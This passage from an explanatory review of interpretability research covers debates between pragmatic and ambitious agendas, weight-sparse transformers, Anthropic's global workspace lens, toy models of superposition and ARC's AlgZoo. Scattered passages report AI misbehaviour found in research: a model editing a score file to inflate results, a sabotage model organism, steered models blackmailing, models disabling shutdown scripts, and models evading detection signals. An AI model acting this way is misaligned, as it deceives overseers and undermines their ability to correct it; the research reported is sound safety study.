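The DeepMind team thinks ambitious work should have to show benefits on tasks, like any other approach. It is cautious because in 2024 it improved a score for how accurately autoencoders reproduce activations, then could not tell how useful the improvement was. Gao's tests are better than that score because a perfect result would mean the explanation is right. Partial results have the same problem, though, because nobody knows how faithful a circuit must be before an auditor can rely on it.

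### DeepMind's premises and the replies

The team is pessimistic about near-complete reverse engineering for several reasons. Networks spread features across layers as well as neurons. Current models write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so an explanation of one predicted token covers very little of what they do. Larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, which suggests that the reconstruction error contains real features and not just interference. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that has been disabled, makes experiments harder to interpret. Networks designed to be interpretable have improved, but the team saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

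Gao responds by citing the field's progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads and did not try to explain the neurons. His group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is harder to make because the earlier researchers studied an existing model while his group trained new ones, but he guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

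Nanda's team also argues that partial understanding has already helped, most clearly with Sonnet. Gao does not deny the short-term value, but he objects that many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough. An undated blog post by yogesh, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the compromise itself: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." This leaves out projects that use a metric to test an explanation. The DeepMind team counts a correct prediction about an intervention as a proxy task, so moving the metric can test whether one has understood something.

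The team bases its case partly on timelines. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five. But it would favour short steps with frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks such research makes faster progress. Another commenter on Gao's essay replied that there may be more than a few years left, and that AI systems might do much of the remaining work. On this view, an agenda is promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, even if its present results are very limited.

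The team's picture of networks also makes complete understanding unattractive. It believes they have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability's successes came from the legible part, and almost nobody has made progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail or put a limit on its effects, and says its case for the pivot does not depend on this picture. Gao's own group accepts that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, which would limit what ambitious interpretability could achieve. Setting a limit on the tail's effects would take some knowledge of the tail, because a rule that rarely matters in ordinary use could still matter on an input an attacker chooses.

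### What happens to a signal under pressure

One of Gao's supporters gave a different reason to want deeper understanding. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then change the model until the signal goes away. As Nanda had pointed out in 2022, this may only teach the model to evade detection. Using the signal to choose among versions of a model creates less pressure to evade detection than training against it, but it still creates some, which limits how useful a partial signal can be.

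With a deeper explanation, developers could find what went wrong and correct the cause, and they might have a signal that is harder to evade. This is plausible but untested, because no one has an explanation complete enough to show that it would survive such pressure. Another commenter noted that in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts. The DeepMind team recognises the milder problem in its own programme, where a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying would do very well on a proxy task but miss real strategic deception.

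### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The best evidence for Gao's optimism is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025), for which his group trained small language models in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary, dense model, each neuron is connected to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers the stream holds for each token). A sparse model has few connections, so it is less able to spread one concept across many channels or mix many concepts in one neuron.

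The models learned to predict Python code written by other language models. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero where components read and write.

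To find circuits, the group wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. One asks whether a string that opened with a single or double quote should close with the same kind. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. Each node $i$ has a learned number $\tau_i$, which decides whether it stays:

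$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \sigma(\tau_i)\,x_i + \bigl(1-\sigma(\tau_i)\bigr)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \min_{\tau}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i \sigma(\tau_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation, $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training text, and $\sigma$ is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A removed node therefore stays at its average whatever the input. The search balances error on the task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, against the number of nodes kept, and the constant $c$ sets their relative weight. Because a step function has no useful slope, the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in its place during the search.

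The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one active on any opening quote and the other positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to predict the matching quote. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine.

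Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same prediction error. In tests of the circuits' faithfulness, holding every node outside a circuit at its average preserved task performance, and removing the few nodes inside it severely damaged performance.

#### A prediction from a circuit

Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it sits inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The same attack worked on dense models of similar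 ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

This result supports ambitious interpretability by the DeepMind team's own standard, since the team's list of acceptable proxy tasks includes adversarial examples that test an explanation. The success is modest, though, because the failure concerns only brackets. The circuit is also harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

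#### Costs and limits

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and they lose that speed when the non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the extra computation but never eliminate it, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but a weaker model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed produces smaller circuits and a more capable model, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

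The explanations also have limits. The group chose three circuits because they looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Some nodes respond to several things. Holding nodes at their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which the circuits do not fully pass. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao adds that randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits, so these results do not amount to an understanding of the whole model.

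#### From new models to existing ones

A sparse model may predict code as well as a dense one but by a different method, and the models people want to audit are dense. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the two are similar. The same tokens tend to be hard to predict for sparse and dense models, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. The bracket attack also transfers, which suggests a shared mechanism. But both findings concern behaviour, and models can make the same errors for different reasons.

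The researchers also tried a more direct approach, training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each stage. The training penalised mistranslations. It also penalised changes in the dense model's predictions when part of the computation ran in the sparse model instead. The researchers then altered the sparse model's signal for quote type, translated the change through a bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

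These experiments show that a meaningful direction in the sparse model corresponds to one in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes with that direction through the same small circuit. For the most capable models, the group suggests bridging only a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. They acknowledge that this might not amount to ambitious reverse engineering, though it could still support a case that a model is safe. Such a project would fit DeepMind's agenda about as well as Gao's.

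### Work since December 2025

Later research has experimented on the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a single weight can be explained on its own, which is difficult because one weight may contribute differently to many circuits. The study used OpenAI's sparse coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights were individually interpretable in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. This result extends the case for sparsity beyond hand-picked circuits. Applying the same analysis to dense models would first require an interpretable way to break down their weights, which the field does not yet have.

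Other groups are building on the idea of sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a sparse model as a controlled testbed for interpretability, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to make finding circuits more efficient. Gao's next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. He thinks studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. These models are small, so the objection from Nanda's team about the cost of applying such methods to frontier models still applies.

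The pragmatic approach faced a harder case in 2026, when Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview to reduce its awareness of being tested and nobody could tell how much of that awareness remained. Gao had warned about this kind of uncertainty. The steering had only a small effect on deception and power-seeking, which could mean that Mythos was mostly well behaved or that the steering had mostly failed. To find out which, researchers would need to know more about how the model represents a test, though perhaps not how the rest of it works.

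## Curiosity-driven science or work directed at a safety goal

Gao disagrees with Nanda's team about how much of a network researchers need to explain, but both want their work to make advanced AI safer. Researchers also disagree about how to choose projects. Some start from a safety problem and work backwards to an experiment, while others start from something that puzzles them and look for a use later, if at all.

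Whether researchers are driven by curiosity or a safety goal does not settle how complete an explanation they seek. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao seeks a complete account of networks, partly for the sake of safety. A developer who trains a probe to catch misuse also has a safety goal but needs very little understanding of the model to reach it. David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, asks what thinking, belief and meaning are. These questions call for a deep account whether or not anyone needs the answers. Jack Lindsey, who leads a small team at Anthropic, supervised a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The project found one informative direction in the model's activations and left most of the model unexplained.

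### The argument from great discoveries

Bau responded to the DeepMind team's post in a workshop talk in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles. In 1609 Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass, ground his own lenses from Murano glass, and raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. Venice's senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no military purpose, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart.

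Bau defends curiosity-driven research but does not oppose practical work. Part of his lab's research looks for gaps between what a model says and what it represents internally. The part he considers most important also has a purpose, which is to expand what people understand, for instance by teaching them things that AI systems have learned and no human knew.

A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story supports a narrower claim, that it is worth applying a tool made for practical work to an old and important question. Galileo also already had the telescope, so looking at the sky took little extra effort.

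Richard, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, made a more general argument. He expects that choosing projects by their theory of change, or by whether they will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important scientific contributions. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the greatest breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

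The examples show that a strict rule would exclude some great work. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about twenty years after he first had the idea of natural selection. But they are weak evidence of how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because people remember Newton and Darwin and forget the curious people who found nothing. Newton himself spent years on alchemy. Unlike mechanics, safety research also has a deadline, because a discovery made after dangerous systems arrive may be too late. It also has to help with a particular problem, whereas Newton's work could matter in ways nobody had chosen.

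Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger. Richard replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it began scaling up models to perform better on measurable tasks. He later clarified that he wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He worried that pragmatic interpretability might end up mainly supplying evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that what Richard called engineering includes much of what most people call science.

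### DeepMind's reply and the two-week limit

Nanda's team concedes that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights and that limiting it might sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this, but they agree that some fraction of the field should work that way. They think too many researchers already do, because many of them enjoy curiosity-driven science most. The team gives no count of projects to support this impression, and it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

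The team treats the choice as an explore-or-exploit problem, since working on one idea leaves less time to look for a better one. It thinks persevering with a great idea is easier than working out which ideas are great. It therefore advises researchers to set a period for free exploration in advance, then look for a task that can validate what they found. Internally, the team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and its members stop every few days to ask what the main idea is. Someone who finishes the exploration period without a task may extend it once, again with a limit. The team allows longer periods where results take longer, as in the design of new architectures.

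A made-up example shows what the rule depends on. Suppose that a researcher has one year, that one idea in ten is good, and that she needs 26 weeks to find out for certain whether an idea is good. If she pursues two ideas to the end, the chance that at least one is good is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Alternatively, she can give each idea two weeks and continue only with one that looks promising. She then has time to try up to 14 ideas and still spend 24 more weeks on one of them. If a good idea looks promising within two weeks with probability $s$, and a bad one never does, her chance of success is

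$$1 - (1 - 0.1\,s)^{14}$$

With $s = 0.5$ the chance of success is 51%, and it drops below 19% only if $s$ is less than about 0.15. So short trials are much better for most projects, even if half of the good ideas look hopeless after two weeks. Richard is in effect claiming that the greatest ideas have a very low $s$. With $s = 0.05$ the chance of success falls to 7%, and two long attempts would be better. Nobody has measured $s$ for interpretability research.

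### Focused and exploratory projects

The DeepMind team accepts projects that start without a goal. In a focused project, researchers choose a North Star and a proxy task at the beginning and use the task to guide their decisions. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end to check what they have learned.

The team's example of a focused project concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. The training data sometimes contains a cue that developers do not want the model to rely on but cannot realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang set out to train a model on data in which every example contained an unwanted cue, and to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the gradients,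 the signals that determine how training adjusts the weights. Ablating the parts of the activations that corresponded to those concepts worked. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project was exploratory. They compared a reasoning model, which developers train to work through problems in writing before answering, with the base model it came from. At each token of the reasoning model's text they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

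$$\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to $x$ as the next token. The large differences came mainly at the start of sentences in which the reasoning model went back over an earlier step, such as those beginning with "Wait". When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. They guessed that the base model already had the skill and that training had taught the reasoning model when to use it.

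To test this, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those moments, a steering vector pushed the base model to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this test after making the discovery. The team accepts that order as long as the test could have failed and measures something outside interpretability. For example, the team would not be satisfied with a claim that an autoencoder feature seems to represent test awareness and has causal effects. It would be more convinced if steering with a vector built from test-related prompts made a model blackmail people more often.

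The team also describes a compromise, in which researchers choose a tentative task, explore for a few days and then reconsider the task. The team used this approach to read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the model showed some awareness of being tested, and odd signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". They report that the reading was much less productive before they had a North Star in mind.

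### Exploration first at Anthropic

Lindsey's team explores more freely. According to a description the DeepMind team wrote with Lindsey's help, his researchers take an interesting question or behaviour and try features, probes, steering and anything else until they work out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

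The DeepMind post's main example of useful pragmatic work is his team's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The steered model blackmailed people more. The DeepMind team agrees that nobody should have optimised for blackmail, because the search could have favoured vectors that simply cause it. Optimising for suppressing test awareness was not enough either, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail, and the researchers had to explore further to understand why.

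The project on the Assistant, led by Christina Lu, ran for a month or two without a clear goal. Her team then found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to track how much the model was behaving as the Assistant. This suggested testing whether keeping activations high along this direction would make the model more resistant to jailbreaks and less sycophantic without reducing its abilities. DeepMind's rule of two-week periods with one extension might have ended the project before it reached this point.

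The DeepMind team thinks this freedom suits Lindsey's group because the group is among the first to study each new Anthropic model and can read private training data, so it is likely to find something important wherever it looks. The team also thinks the group's members have unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. It expects few of its readers to have either advantage. It advises readers who have explored several times without validating anything to do focused work for a while, because the skills they gain will help when they explore again.

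### Whether basic findings travel

The case for curiosity-driven research depends on other people eventually using its findings. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much research on interpretability and analysis influences natural language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from papers at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

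Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they knew the average papers and not only the famous ones.

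Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of those from outside the subfield proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield did not draw heavily on any interpretability work, and Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability probably did not drive the most influential work. Respondents to their survey considered interpretability less important for engineering large language models than for the other four areas they were asked about.

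These results are weak evidence about this dispute. The study counts any work that deepens understanding of language technology, including datasets that measure stereotypes, so much of the work it covers is not mechanistic. It leaves out papers from machine learning conferences and the blog posts where much mechanistic work appears. It also measures influence on a research field, not on safety, and does not distinguish curiosity-driven work from work that began with a goal. Several respondents rejected the question of impact altogether. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

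There is less evidence that findings have shaped architectures. Potts cites the clearest case, in which induction heads helped researchers design state space models. The DeepMind team argues that most insights into today's models will not be directly useful for safety, because future systems will differ. In its view, such work mainly shows which methods of investigation succeed, and this favours exploration that produces a reusable tool.

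### The global workspace study

In July 2026, Anthropic published a large piece of open-ended science, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues). According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain does most of its processing in separate, unconscious systems, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can read. The researchers asked whether language models have developed anything that plays a similar role.

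They looked for internal states that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the words the model may produce now or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The researchers averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts so that the result reflects what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts. To read an activation, they multiplied it by $J_\ell$ and applied the model's usual final step to get a ranked list of words.

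The lens often showed words for concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the research, describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" similarly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Removing the strongest of these patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model could still write fluently.

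The uses Anthropic reported with the paper are mostly in audits. In one scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file to make its results look better, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The false entries were visible without the lens, but the lens added a sign of intent. The lens also showed "secretly" and "fraud" in a model organism that writes sabotaged code, even on ordinary requests when its output looked unremarkable. The researchers also used their theory to design a training method. They trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted and asked to reflect on its conduct, and it then behaved dishonestly less often during uninterrupted tasks.

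Outsiders could try the method immediately because Anthropic released code and an online demonstration. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation for a wider audience, reproduces a small example on an open model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains several independent assessments. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they stress differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of activity that circulates and sustains itself.

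In his commentary in the same collection, Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He wants to try the lens when auditing Gemini and predicts it will be moderately useful, about as useful as sparse autoencoders, and take fewer resources to build. He expects it to suggest explanations for suspicious behaviour more reliably than it confirms them, and to raise many false alarms. He is less convinced by some of the safety demonstrations. For instance, removing signs of test awareness led Sonnet 4.5 to attempt blackmail, but this may have worked partly by changing the words the model wrote as it reasoned. He also thinks other theories could have suggested the training method.

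Nanda found the comparison with consciousness the least interesting claim in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. The paper's lens refines the older logit lens, so someone who started from the problem of auditing models might also have built it. But the researchers were looking only for states that a model could report, and they were surprised to find that the model also used those states to reason. Because it does, the lens might reveal a plan that the model has not written down.

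## Toy models or production models

Researchers have to choose how large and realistic a network to study and how much of it to explain, and more of one usually means less of the other. Nobody can yet completely explain a network complex enough that it might scheme. Gurnee and colleagues searched for a workspace in Claude, a production model, while Gao's group at OpenAI trained small models of its own.

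### Five kinds of network

| Network | Example | What it allows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic toy network | A few hundred weights trained to find the second-largest number in a list | Researchers choose the task and the data, so they can check an explanation against known facts. Experiments are very cheap. | It may have little in common with a language model. |
| Small language model | GPT-2 Small, from 2019, with about 124 million weights | It handles real text, and researchers can compare their results with years of earlier work. | Nobody knows its true features, and it cannot carry out long tasks. |
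| Open mid-size model | Qwen 3.6 27B | Anyone with suitable hardware can read and change its activations while it reasons in writing. | Experiments cost more, and the most capable models may behave differently. |
| Model organism | The code-writing model with the 2024 trigger | Researchers know which flaw it has because they put it there. | The flaw may differ from one that arises by itself. |
| Deployed frontier model | Claude or Gemini | It shows the behaviour people worry about, in the systems they worry about. | Usually only the developer can look inside, and experiments are slow and expensive. |

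Closed models are hard to study, even for researchers at a rival laboratory. Nanda's team stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling its shutdown script by making the prompt clearer, but another group, Palisade, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally disabled the script. Nanda's team could only guess why, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By contrast, anyone with a laptop can study toy networks. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers a new one most months and invites readers to work out its algorithm. In one puzzle, the network reads ten tokens and predicts how many different symbols they contain.

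### Superposition in a toy model

The best-known toy result concerns superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Nobody could show this directly in a language model, because nobody had a list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by defining the features themselves.

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the $n$ numbers into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuild the originals:

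$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. The bias $b$ shifts each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. To see what the network had stored, the researchers measured the length of each feature's direction, $W_i$, and how much it overlapped with the others. The length is near zero for a feature the network has not stored.

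Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. With the ReLU, it still did this when every feature was always active. As features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting some directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, usually in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

When a network has only five features to store in two dimensions, their arrangement can be plotted in full. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

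#### Why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile

An example with two equally important features and one dimension shows the reason. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. The network could store only $x_1$ and always guess the average value, $p/2$, for $x_2$. Or it could store both in opposite directions, as $h = x_1 - x_2$, and rebuild them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

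If only $x_1$ is active, the second method makes no error, because the ReLU turns the unwanted negative value for $x_2$ into zero. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. With $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, for instance, $h$ is 0.5 and the network returns 0.5 and 0. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, and the square of the smaller of two random values averages 1/6. The expected losses are therefore

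$$L_{\text{one}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad L_{\text{both}} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Storing both features is better when the probability $p$ that each is active is less than 4/7, or about 57%. Storing both has four times the loss of storing one when the features are always active, and about a ninth of the loss when each is active 10% of the time.

The pentagon also depends on a negative bias. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength makes its neighbours look active at $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. The bias pushes these false signals below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero.

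### What carried over to large models

Elhage and colleagues could see superposition directly because they had created the features, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their general picture has held up well since. Sparse autoencoders rely on it, although the number of features an autoencoder finds is weak evidence by itself, since researchers choose the size of its dictionary.

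*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides a better test of whether toy models can predict how large models behave. As language models grow, their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls along a smooth curve. The study trained toy models similar to Elhage's with 10,240 features. When these models stored many more features than they had dimensions, their loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. A likely reason is that the squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so interference halves when the width doubles. The open language models in the study followed about the same curve. Something other than superposition could also produce that curve, but a numerical prediction from a toy model held for large models.

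The details of the toy model are less dependable. *Alternative Models of Superposition* reports that when the loss counted errors only on active features, the network packed dozens of features, instead of five, into two dimensions. The researchers spent about 30 hours on the work and were not confident in it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and reports that whether the network stores all the features or sacrifices some depends on the data and the width. To predict which arrangement a production model uses, researchers would need to know how often its features occur and how much each one matters.

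Toy models also help researchers study problems first found in large models. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace which features led a model to a particular output. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that Anthropic's researchers chose to study single outputs mainly to avoid interference weights, which are connections between features that arise from superposition and obscure how the model works in general. The paper studies these weights in toy models, where the true features are known.

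*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used Elhage's network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The correct split is known in advance to be one mechanism for each column of $W$, so errors are easy to spot. Failing this test would be a good reason not to try the method on a language model, though passing does not prove that it would work there.

### AlgZoo and the case for small models

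In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, responded to the debate between pragmatic and ambitious researchers with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. If they cannot fully explain a network with a few hundred weights, they have little basis for claiming they will fully explain one with billions.

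#### What counts as an explanation

ARC defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance that researchers deduce from its weights, rather than measure by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. A crude deduction would be that a network choosing among ten options is right 10% of the time.

ARC compares the accuracy of such estimates with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate with a typical error of

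$$\sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2 percentage points. For a tiny network this takes a fraction of a second.

The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance. A check that could equally have gone either way adds one bit, and any remaining gap between the estimated and true accuracy adds more. ARC claims full understanding only if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, roughly how far training had to narrow down the possibilities.

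#### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. The network starts with $h_0 = 0$ and computes

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

Its highest score should be for the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and 10 weights. It reads two numbers and has to pick the position of the second-largest. ARC also wrote a perfect version by hand. After reading $x_0$, its neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. After reading $x_1$, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The output weights turn these into a score of $x_1 - x_0$ for the first position and $x_0 - x_1$ for the second. If $x_1$ is larger, the first position scores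 higher, which is correct because $x_0$ is the second-largest number.

The trained network is nearly the same. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this gap to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately.

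The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four easy regions, and 22 for the near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about the same number of bits, so it considers the network fully understood.

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would have been too wasteful to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network.

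The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for features instead. It found one neuron that holds the largest number before the latest one, and another that holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Other neurons track the maximum with one recent number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

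ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its handmade version. It had explained five, and most of the other 11 have many strong connections. Its approximations were also less accurate for more complex neurons. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough.

Readers made some progress in a discussion headed *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One described four neurons fairly accurately using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that setting every input except the largest two to zero raised accuracy to 100%, and that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network. Another analysis described how the hidden state rotates as the network reads the list. Someone asked whether that argument could be turned into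 an estimate of accuracy derived from the weights rather than from observed correlations. Whoever posted the analysis added more work but was not sure it met the request.

#### How far the argument reaches

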